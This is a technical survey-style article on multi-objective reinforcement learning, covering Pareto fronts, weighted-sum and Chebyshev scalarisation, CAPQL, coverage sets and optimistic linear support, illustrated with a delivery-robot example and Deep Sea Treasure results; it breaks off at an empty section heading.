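# Multi-objective reinforcement learning and the generalisation of learned reward functions

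## Rewards with several components and the policies they leave unranked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted:

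$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. When the reward is a single number, this model has two useful properties. First, any two policies can be compared from a given starting state, because each has one expected return. Second, the search for a best policy can be limited to simple ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) restates the classical theorem that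 some optimal policy always takes one fixed action in each state, without randomness or memory of earlier steps. Both properties can fail when the reward has several components.

Most practical tasks do have several aims, and the aims conflict. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Water that they store for the summer raises the flood risk in spring. A multi-objective Markov decision process keeps everything in the ordinary model except the reward, which becomes a vector with one component for each objective. Returns are then vectors too, and a policy $\pi$ has a value vector, its expected return on each objective:

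$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

One reservoir policy may generate more power than another but control floods less well, and nothing in the model determines which is better.

Some comparisons are still easy. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

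$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for some } i$$

The Pareto front consists of the value vectors of all policies that no other policy dominates. Hayes and colleagues instead apply the term to the policies themselves, while *MO-Playground* (2026), a paper on multi-objective learning for robots, calls the policies the "Pareto set" and their vectors the "Pareto front". The second usage is worth adopting because several policies can share one vector.

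Discarding dominated policies requires knowing only that the user always prefers more of one objective when there is no less of any other. Any scalarisation function (a function that turns a vector of returns into one number) that reflects this preference ranks a dominated policy below the policy that dominates it. Dominance does not rank the remaining policies against each other.

### Three routes and a coin

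A delivery robot might have two objectives, speed and care, and three possible routes. Route A is fast and reckless, with a value vector of (10, 0). Route B is a mediocre compromise at (4, 4), and route C is slow and gentle at (0, 10). None of the three dominates another, because in any pair the route that scores higher on speed scores lower on care.

If the robot flips a fair coin before each delivery and takes A on heads and C on tails, its expected return is (5, 5), which is higher than B's on both objectives.

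| Policy | Speed | Care | Only fixed routes allowed | Coin flips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | on the front | on the front |
| Always B | 4 | 4 | on the front | dominated |
| Always C | 0 | 10 | on the front | on the front |
| A or C by fair coin | 5 | 5 | not available | on the front |

The coin need not be fair. If the robot takes A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, its value vector is $(10p,\ 10(1-p))$, which dominates B for any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. When randomisation is allowed, the front is the straight line from A to C, and B lies below it.

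The same geometry holds in general. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) study long-run average costs instead of discounted rewards. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a system that settles under every policy into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. They prove that the value vectors attainable by all policies, including randomised ones, are exactly the weighted averages of those attainable by deterministic policies. These vectors fill a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), and the front lies on its boundary. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The policies at neighbouring corners differ in the action at one state, so a policy anywhere on the edge between them needs to randomise only in that state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024)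 describes the corresponding polytope for long-term returns. A front with infinitely many points therefore has a finite description, which helps in computing it.

Randomness is not necessary. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from a 1982 paper by White, with one state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. An agent that always takes the third action collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ on each objective. An agent that alternates between the first two collects $3/(1-\gamma^2)$ on one objective and $3\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ on the other. At $\gamma = 0.9$, alternating returns about (15.8, 14.2) and always taking the third action returns (10, 10). The alternating policy dominates whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half, and it only needs to remember which action it took last. The delivery robot could similarly take A on odd days and C on even days, if its return covers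 many deliveries. Route B is undominated only if the robot must take the same route every time.

Whether to allow such policies depends on the application. Roijers and colleagues point out that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Hayes and colleagues rule out any reservoir policy with some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, whatever its other outcomes. When the robot flips a coin, no single delivery is worth (5, 5). Half the parcels arrive fast after a careless trip and half arrive late, so a customer who cares about each delivery rather than the average may reasonably prefer B. The Pareto front therefore depends on which policies are allowed as well as on the environment, and two groups that allow different policies can correctly compute different fronts for the same robot.

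### Neighbouring problems

Multi-task learning also involves several reward functions, but the agent has one task at a time. The robot might go to one address today and another tomorrow, whereas a multi-objective robot has to be quick and careful on the same trip. The two problems can still be mathematically similar. Successor features, a technique for carrying knowledge from one task to another, split a single reward into features of the state and a set of task weights, and Hayes and colleagues class this as a special case of the multi-objective problem with linear weights. They object to using it as a substitute on practical grounds. Engineers usually build the single reward out of separate measurements, so the method would discard those measurements and then partly reconstruct them from data.

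In constrained learning, the user ranks policies by setting limits on some objectives and maximising the others. A policy that breaks any limit ranks below every policy that respects them all, however well it does on the other objectives. Suppose the robot's owner demands an expected care score of at least 4 and otherwise wants speed. If the robot must always take the same route, the best choice is B. If it can randomise, the best policy is to take A on six deliveries in ten and C on the rest, for expected scores of (6, 4).

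Several agents with separate rewards pose a different problem, since each controls its own actions and may work against the others. Some researchers have modelled one agent's objectives as separate agents that vote or reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing only its own choice. Hayes and colleagues firmly reject this approach because voting rules and equilibria are meant for parties with their own interests and offer no guarantee to a single user who holds all the objectives. A Nash equilibrium can even be Pareto-dominated. They see no such problem with the reverse, in which an altruistic agent treats the welfare of other agents as its objectives.

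### The case against one hand-tuned sum

Engineers mostly do without multi-objective methods. They write a single reward as a sum of bonuses and penalties, train a policy, watch what it does, adjust the weights and train again. Hayes and colleagues object to this on several grounds. The plainest is that the engineer sees only the policies produced by a handful of weightings and stops at the first acceptable one, which can be arbitrarily far from the best available.

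Changing a component's weight also does not change the result in proportion, so an engineer who doubles the reward for power output should not expect twice the power. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models learned to write process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. A reward that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax produced a syntax score of 0.662, while the reward it was compared with produced 0.926. Weighting failed completely with a Llama model and partly steered a Qwen model, so the size of the problem varies with the system.

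People also find the tuning hard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's preferences between video clips. Five saw only the return their weights gave each clip. They changed the weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of runs. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. They made 44 changes on average, and their policies landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were small and the standard errors were near 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the finding that trained people struggle to set eight weights is more credible.

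Another objection is that a government or the people around the lake should decide the balance between floods and irrigation. With a summed reward, an engineer sets that balance in code before anyone has seen the options. Roijers and colleagues add, from decision analysis, that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives.

Summing the components also hides the reasons for a decision. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a household robot smashes a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. With a single reward, the owner could learn only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate components, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and object to the robot's priorities, and these two problems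 need different fixes.

The remaining objections to using a single reward are that the agent must be retrained when preferences change, and that some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards. Some researchers dispute the second objection, holding that one scalar reward is enough for any goal.

As evidence, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a transmission part whose piston should engage quickly and smoothly while losing little torque. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) learned a control signal on an approximate model of the clutch, then improved it on the real device using a different reward, based on the measured torque loss. Each reward was a single number, and the results were acceptable. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013), in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, tried several scalarisation functions on the clutch, compared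 the approximate Pareto front that each could reach, and used a simple search over the parameters to find further trade-offs. According to Hayes and colleagues, some of the resulting policies were better than those of the first study. The comparison covers only one device, and the later study still combined the objectives into a single number each time it trained, so it supports searching systematically over trade-offs but is not evidence against scalar rewards as such.

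Language models now do much of the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes the reward as code, reads a report on the trained policy and revises the code. Most of these rewards are again weighted sums, and later rounds yield smaller gains, probably because they mainly adjust coefficients. High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the environment's standard reward, although it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on the environment's separate reward for human preferences, which reflected problems that the standard reward did not.

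### Rewards written by hand and rewards fitted to data

All these rewards are formulas that a person or a language model wrote down. A learned reward is instead a function fitted to data such as demonstrations, comparisons or videos. In the common method for comparisons, which Muslimani and colleagues describe, a person watches two recorded runs and picks the better one. The reward function predicts totals $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two runs, the model gives the first run a probability of $e^{G_1}/(e^{G_1}+e^{G_2})$ of being preferred, and training adjusts the function until these probabilities fit people's choices. The data constrain the reward only in situations like those in the recordings. Elsewhere, as *GIFT* (2026) warns, a learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values, for instance when a scene contains new objects. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference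 Feedback* (2026) tests for this by swapping the colours in a scene, which exposes a reward that relied on colour. Training a policy on the learned reward makes the problem worse, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that was rare in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the resulting mismatch between how well the reward predicts preferences on its training data and on the behaviour of the optimised policy. With several objectives, the damage can be confined to one component. If a clock measures the robot's speed and a fitted model scores its care, an unfamiliar street can corrupt the care score without affecting the speed measurement, and a policy may then appear to dominate another when it does not.

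## Weighted sums and other scalarisation functions

The simplest way to rank the policies that dominance leaves unranked is to take a weighted sum of each value vector. This is linear scalarisation. Someone picks a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each policy gets the score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = w_1V_1^{\pi} + w_2V_2^{\pi} + \dots$ Averages and discounted sums are linear too, so the agent can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and end up with the same score:

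$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

A weighted sum with fixed weights turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, so every existing single-reward algorithm applies. Non-linear scalarisation functions lose this property, which causes much of the trouble with them. Some methods that look different also use weighted sums. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines one that imposes constraints, and concludes that in practice it is a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

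### Q-learning with a vector for each action

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent keeps a table in which each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), instead store a vector in each entry, with one component per objective.

1. In state $s$ the agent scalarises the vector of every action and usually takes the action with the best score. Now and then it takes a random action, to keep exploring.
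2. The environment returns a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ and a next state $s'$.
3. The agent scalarises the vectors in $s'$ and finds the best-scoring action there, $a^*$.
4. It moves each component of the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards the new evidence:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a^*) - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

Every component of the target uses the same $a^*$. Suppose the old estimate is (2, 2), the reward is (1, 0), and the next state offers two actions worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). With a weight of 0.6 on the first objective, $a^*$ is the first action. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is (10, 0), and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to (2.8, 1.8). If each component took its own maximum, the target would be (10, 9), which combines the benefits of two actions even though the agent can take only one.

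### Why no weights select route B

If the delivery robot's reward gives speed a weight of $w$ and care a weight of $1-w$, route A, at (10, 0), scores $10w$ and route C, at (0, 10), scores $10(1-w)$. Route B, at (4, 4), always scores 4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, so A or C always scores at least 5 and the weighted sum never selects B. This is true even when the robot must stick to one route and nothing dominates B.

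The reason is visible on a plot with speed on the horizontal axis and care on the vertical. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the score means sliding this line outwards, without changing its slope, to the last attainable point it touches. B sits in a dent behind the straight line from A to C, so whatever the weights, the sliding line passes B before it reaches at least one of A and C.

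In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) concluded that scalarisation has "fundamental limitations" for finding Pareto-optimal policies, and argued for learning a set of policies that approximates the front. The shape of the front determines how many of these policies a weighted sum misses. In one version of Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid game with a trade-off between time and treasure, weighted sums can reach only four of the ten Pareto-optimal deterministic policies.

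### The convexity reply and its limit

B is on the front only if policies may not be chosen by tossing the coin. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) generalise this point in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They consider discounted, infinite-horizon problems with finitely many states and actions, and allow every stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They prove that the value vectors of these policies form a convex set, which has no dents, so every point on the front touches one of the sliding lines. Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for some weights.

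The result also follows from older work on constrained decision problems, as Lu and colleagues note. We can describe a policy by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. The lists of frequencies that policies can attain form a convex set. The value vector is a linear function of these frequencies, so the value vectors also form a convex set. The objection to weighted sums still holds for deterministic policies.

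Even for randomised policies, being optimal for some weights is a weak property. At equal weights, route A, route C and every mixture of the two score 5. Both (5, 5) and (10, 0) are therefore optimal, and the agent cannot use the score to choose between them. Raising the speed weight to 0.51 makes A score higher than C and every mixture of the two.

Lu and colleagues use a small example with two states and two actions in each. The four deterministic policies have returns from the first state of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). A mixture of the second and third dominates the last, so the front consists of two straight segments joining the first three points. If the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, (4, 8.5) is optimal. Between 1/6 and 1/2 it is (6.5, 8), and above 1/2 it is (12.5, 2). Every other point on the front is optimal only at exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2, where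 it ties with a whole segment. Sampled weights will almost never equal those values, and most algorithms tend towards deterministic policies. In practice, therefore, weighted sums return the corners of the front, even though the theorem covers all of it.

### CAPQL bends the flat edges

Lu and colleagues propose a fix, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL). It adds the same bonus to every component of the reward:

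$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \beta\,H(\pi(s))\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus and $H$ is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Because it is strongly concave, the bonus makes the flat edges of the front curve outwards, so each weight vector has a single best point, which moves continuously along the front as the weights change.

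However, the bonus means that the agent no longer maximises the original objectives. For a single delivery, the best policy under the bonus takes each route with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. At equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the robot takes A and C 42% of the time each and B the remaining 16%. Its value vector is about (4.84, 4.84), which the plain coin flip dominates. At $\beta = 0.2$, the robot almost never takes B, and the vector comes within 0.01 of (5, 5). But the policy is again very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Raising the speed weight from 0.5 to 0.55 makes the robot take A more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% at $\beta = 1$.

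Lu and colleagues saw the same trade-off on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but the strongest they tried, 0.8, lowered the final performance. In 2023, CAPQL beat two earlier weighted-sum methods on four simulated robots. The tests used only weights within 22.5 degrees of an even weighting, so they provide little evidence about lopsided preferences.

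More recent work supports the diagnosis of bias. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) computed solutions for 100 weight vectors in a problem with four states and two actions. Plain weighted sums gave only the corners of the Pareto front. CAPQL also gave points between the corners, but covered the front unevenly. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* presents CAPQL as a defence of weighted sums, since CAPQL's extra term stabilises training and leaves the underlying target linear.

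### Chebyshev scalarisation

Another option is to change the shape of the line. Chebyshev scalarisation (many papers spell it Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}^*$, which is at least as good on each objective as any policy can be. A policy's score is its largest weighted shortfall from that point, and the lowest score wins:

$$C(\mathbf{V},\mathbf{w}) = \max_i\; w_i\,\lvert z_i^* - V_i\rvert$$

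For the delivery robot, with the ideal point at (10, 10) and equal weights, the scores are:

| Policy | Weighted shortfall in speed | Weighted shortfall in care | Chebyshev score (lowest wins) | Weighted sum (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Always C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A or C by fair coin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

B has the best Chebyshev score of the fixed routes for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. If the robot may choose its route by flipping a coin, the Chebyshev score selects (5, 5), which the weighted sum scores the same as A and C. Points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right-angled corner, so the score can select a point in a dent in the Pareto front.

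The function depends only on the worst shortfall, so improving any other objective does not change the score. At equal weights, a policy worth (4, 7) would score 3, the same as B, although it dominates B.

Learning with it is also harder. The agent does not know the ideal point in advance, so Van Moffaert and colleagues use the best value so far on each objective plus a small constant, which means the target moves during training. A worse problem is that the agent can no longer apply the weights to each reward as it arrives. Suppose the agent has already collected (6, 0) and can finish with either (3, 3) or (0, 5), with the same ideal point and equal weights. Lower scores are better. If the agent scores only the rewards still to come, (3, 3) gets 3.5 and (0, 5) gets 5, so it chooses (3, 3). But the totals are (9, 3) and (6, 5), which score 3.5 and 2.5, so (0, 5) is the better choice. Because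 the right action depends on the rewards already collected, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, add those rewards to the state, along with the time step, which determines how heavily to discount the rest. This makes the table much bigger. The 2013 algorithm does not keep a running total of rewards.

Even with that correction, averaging can mislead the agent. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, the utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action leads to a state with two possible endings, (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9. An agent that breaks this tie at random records their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5. It then prefers an alternative with the vector (8, −3, −3) and a utility of 7, so it ends up with the worse policy even though the environment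 is deterministic. When the agent broke ties by a fixed rule, this happened in almost 30% fewer of all the trials, but it did not stop. Under a weighted sum, the average of two tied vectors has the same score as each of them, so the problem does not arise.

Non-linear functions are also sensitive to overestimation, which is common in Q-learning. At a speed weight of 0.63, route A narrowly beats B on the Chebyshev score, with 3.70 against 3.78 (lower is better). If the agent overestimates every component of every route by 1, B wins with 3.15 against 3.33. The same error raises all weighted sums equally, so it does not change the agent's choice. Vamplew and colleagues found the same contrast when they added uniform errors to ten policies in Deep Sea Treasure.

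### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation

Neural networks learn by following gradients, and the Chebyshev maximum has a poor one. It depends only on whichever objective is currently worst, as Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain, and it jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation. Written so that the highest score wins, it is

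$$u(\mathbf{V},\mathbf{w}) = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i^* - V_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

When the smoothing parameter $\mu > 0$ is small, the largest shortfall dominates the sum and the function is close to Chebyshev. As $\mu$ grows, the other shortfalls count more and the ranking approaches that of a weighted sum. At equal weights and $\mu = 1$, route B scores −3.69 and A scores −5.01, so B wins. At $\mu = 10$, B scores −9.93 and A −9.74, and B again cannot be selected. Murillo-González and colleagues warn of this and adjust $\mu$ during training, lowering it as learning proceeds and raising it when the gradients of different objectives conflict.

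Kubo and colleagues prove three results about this function, assuming finitely many states and actions, discounting, randomised stationary policies and strictly positive weights. Under these assumptions, the attainable value vectors form a convex polytope.

Each preference has exactly one best value vector, and that vector is Pareto-optimal. Ranking policies by $u$ is the same as ranking them by the sum of exponentials, lowest first. If two different vectors tied for best, the point halfway between them would also be attainable, and its sum would be strictly lower because exponentials curve upwards, so neither vector could have been the best. The best vector is Pareto-optimal because an improvement on any objective raises $u$.

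They also prove that every Pareto-optimal vector is the best one for some preference, so an engineer who sweeps through the preferences misses nothing.

The third result is that the best vector changes continuously with the preference. As long as every weight stays above a fixed positive minimum, a change in the preference moves the best vector by at most a constant times the size of that change. The constant in the proof grows exponentially as $\mu$ shrinks, so the proven guarantee is weakest where the function is closest to Chebyshev.

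The delivery robot shows what this buys. When it can randomise between A and C, setting the derivative of $u$ to zero gives the share of deliveries on which it should take A:

$$p = w + \frac{\mu}{10}\,\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

If the formula gives a number outside 0 to 1, the robot takes one route every time. At $\mu = 1$, a speed weight of 0.5 gives (5, 5) and a weight of 0.6 gives about (6.4, 3.6). At a weight of 0.6, a weighted sum would have jumped to (10, 0), as does the smooth function at $\mu = 10$. For very small $\mu$ the share is $w$, so in this case the behaviour changes much more gradually with the weight than the general bound suggests.

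The theorems apply only to the convex set. If the robot must keep to one route, there is no halfway point to rule out ties, and a small change in the speed weight near 0.625 still switches the best route from B to A. The guarantees are about value vectors, so several policies may achieve the best value vector. Kubo and colleagues do not extend the analysis to neural networks.

That last gap also affects the reply about convexity. Lu and colleagues make the set of value vectors convex by allowing every randomised policy, but a network represents only a limited family of policies, whose value vectors may well form a non-convex set. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that take the weights as an input, includes tasks with highly non-convex fronts. Smooth Tchebycheff, with an ideal point estimated during training, was the most robust of the scalarisation functions tested on these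 tasks.

### Deep Sea Treasure and Four-Room

Deep Sea Treasure is the standard test problem for scalarisation functions. The agent steers a submarine through a grid of 10 by 11 cells holding ten treasures, with values from 1 to 124. The more valuable treasures are further away, and each step takes one unit of time. The shortest path to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto front is concave, so maximising a weighted sum should find only its two ends.

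Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013) reported that linear Q-learning found two of the ten policies and Chebyshev Q-learning found eight. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison and added Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in a single run and needs no weights. They trained the two scalarised methods once for each of 11 weight settings, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps each. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

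| Measure | Linear | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Number of solutions | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Distance to the true front (lower is better) | 4.123 | 3.611 | 0.137 | 0 |

Hypervolume, the area between the solutions and a fixed reference point, differs little between the methods. Linear Q-learning reaches 97% of the maximum hypervolume even though it finds only a fifth of the front. The methods differ clearly in the number of solutions they find, the distance from those solutions to the true front, and the gaps between neighbouring solutions. The gap measure is 344 for linear Q-learning, 260 for Chebyshev and 10 for Pareto Q-learning.

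The reference point explains the odd result. Shah and Jeewa set it at a treasure of 0 and a time score of −50. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of one per step can never total more than 10, so the time score cannot fall below −10. The most valuable treasure, which all three methods found, accounts for about 770 units of area by itself. Moving the reference point to −10 would subtract the same 744 units from every column and make the gap easy to see, leaving roughly 33 for linear, 35 for Chebyshev and 57 for Pareto Q-learning.

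Pareto Q-learning did even better than it appears from the table, because the one solution it missed is not on the Pareto front at this discount factor. That solution is the treasure worth 24, thirteen steps away, which has a discounted treasure of 6.78 and a time score of −7.46. The treasure worth 16 is only nine steps away and is better on both objectives, with a discounted treasure of 6.89 and a time score of −6.13.

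The Chebyshev Q-learning result is more puzzling, since the method found eight policies in 2013 but only three in Shah and Jeewa's study. The two studies counted policies differently, which may explain some of the gap. In the earlier study, a single weight setting could contribute six policies during learning. Shah and Jeewa evaluated only the current policy for each setting, and they saw both scalarised methods find solutions and later lose them. The update in both studies also scores only future rewards, without the running total that a non-linear function needs. Finding three of the ten policies is therefore evidence about this algorithm with these 11 weights, and much weaker evidence about the Chebyshev function itself.

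The second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives. The agent collects red circles, green triangles and blue squares on its way to a goal. Shah and Jeewa used 64 weight settings and trained for 800,000 steps on each. They could not run Pareto Q-learning because its table does not scale to so many states. They also could not measure the distance to the true front, which is unknown. This time the linear method had the higher hypervolume, 71.38 against 49 for the Chebyshev method. It also found more solutions, although the counts are 12 and 9 in the paper's table and 14 and 11 in its text. On either count, most of the 64 runs were redundant. The geometry of weighted sums explains this for the linear method, since a wide range of weights leads to the same corner. The linear solutions favoured red circles, while most of the Chebyshev ones balanced triangles and squares.

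Shah and Jeewa recommend moving from repeated scalarised runs to methods that learn the whole set at once. Their evidence that such a method is better comes entirely from Deep Sea Treasure, which Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, had already called "quite basic" and not always representative of practical problems. Four-Room supports the narrower point that Chebyshev's ability to reach concave parts of a front does not make it the better choice when the front's shape is unknown. In that case, hypervolume can show which of two methods did better, but not how much both missed.

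## Learning a whole set of Pareto-optimal policies

If a designer knows the user's scalarisation function before training, one policy is enough, but often nobody knows it. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that should keep both journey times and pollution low. The operator pays for pollution with tradable credits whose price changes daily, and working out a new policy each morning may take too long. Instead, the operator can compute a set of policies once that includes the best policy for each possible price, and look up the right one each day.

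There are two views of what such a set should contain. The axiomatic view defines it as the Pareto front. In the utility-based view, the set needs only the policies that some plausible user would pick, because someone will eventually choose one policy, and that choice amounts to applying a scalarisation function, even if it is never stated. Hayes and colleagues prefer the utility-based view because the full front can be too large to compute, and much of the effort may go into policies of little value to the actual user. It is also more general, since it yields the Pareto front whenever the assumptions about users require it.

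### Coverage sets

A coverage set contains a best policy for every scalarisation function in a given class. When several policies tie, it needs only one of them. A convex coverage set (CCS) covers all weighted sums:

$$\text{for every } \mathbf{w} \text{ there is a } \pi \in \text{CCS with } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \text{ for all policies } \pi'$$

A Pareto coverage set contains undominated policies only and, for every possible policy, includes one that dominates it or has the same value vector. It serves any user whose utility never falls when an objective improves. For the delivery robot, with routes A at (10, 0), B at (4, 4) and C at (0, 10), the smallest sufficient sets are:

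| Assumption about users | Robot must keep to one route | Robot may flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Utility is a weighted sum | A and C | A and C |
| Utility never falls when an objective improves | A, B and C | A and C, mixed in any proportion |

The robot needs B only when users may have non-linear utilities and also forbid randomisation. Roijers and colleagues show that this holds in general. If users accept random policies and judge them by their average returns, a convex coverage set of deterministic policies is enough, because mixing neighbouring policies produces the rest of the front.

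A mixture of policies is Pareto-optimal only if the policies are neighbours on the front. In Lu and colleagues' example from the previous section, the front has corners at (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). An even mixture of the two outer corners has value (8.25, 5.25). A mixture of (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) can reach (8.25, 6.25), which dominates the even mixture.

### Optimistic linear support

The simplest way to build a convex coverage set is to train an ordinary single-objective algorithm once for each of many weight vectors. This is an outer-loop method, and many of its runs can be redundant, as in the Four-Room environment. Optimistic linear support uses the results so far to choose the next weights.

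With two objectives and a weight of $w$ on the first, a policy's score is a straight line when plotted against $w$. The best known score at each $w$ is the highest of these lines, so its graph is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and the weights at these kinks are the corner weights. On Lu and colleagues' problem, which also has a dominated policy at (10, 2.5), the search goes as follows.

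1. The algorithm trains at the two extremes. It finds (4, 8.5) at $w = 0$ and (12.5, 2) at $w = 1$.
2. The lines for these policies, $8.5 - 4.5w$ and $2 + 10.5w$, cross at $w = 0.433$, where both score 6.55. Training at this corner weight finds (6.5, 8), which scores 7.35.
3. The new line creates corners at $w = 1/6$ and $w = 1/2$. The algorithm estimates how much an undiscovered policy could gain at each. The true best score is a convex function of $w$, so it cannot rise above a straight line drawn between two weights where the best score is already known. At 1/2 this ceiling is 7.96 and the best known score is 7.25, a possible gain of 0.71. At 1/6 the possible gain is only 0.31, so the algorithm trains at 1/2 first.
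4. Neither corner yields a better score. No corners remain, and the search stops after five runs with all three policies.

Searching only the corner weights is sufficient because the best known score is linear between neighbouring corners, while the true best score is convex. The gap between the two scores is therefore largest at a corner, so if no corner weight offers an improvement, no other weight does either. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits this theorem to Roijers and uses it to choose training weights. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that such a search ends after finitely many steps, because a finite set of deterministic policies can create only a finite number of corners.

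These results assume that each run finds the best policy for its weights. Suppose training at 0.433 had stalled at (10, 2.5), which scores 5.75. The algorithm would have discarded it, found no more corners, and stopped without finding (6.5, 8). In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) used neural networks for the individual runs and acknowledged that deep Q-learning gives no bound on its error, so the ceiling becomes a heuristic for ordering the runs. They also saved training time by starting each network from the one trained on the nearest objective weights. Copying every layer except the last, which they reset, worked better than copying the whole network. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same search to an electricity grid.

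### Pareto Q-learning

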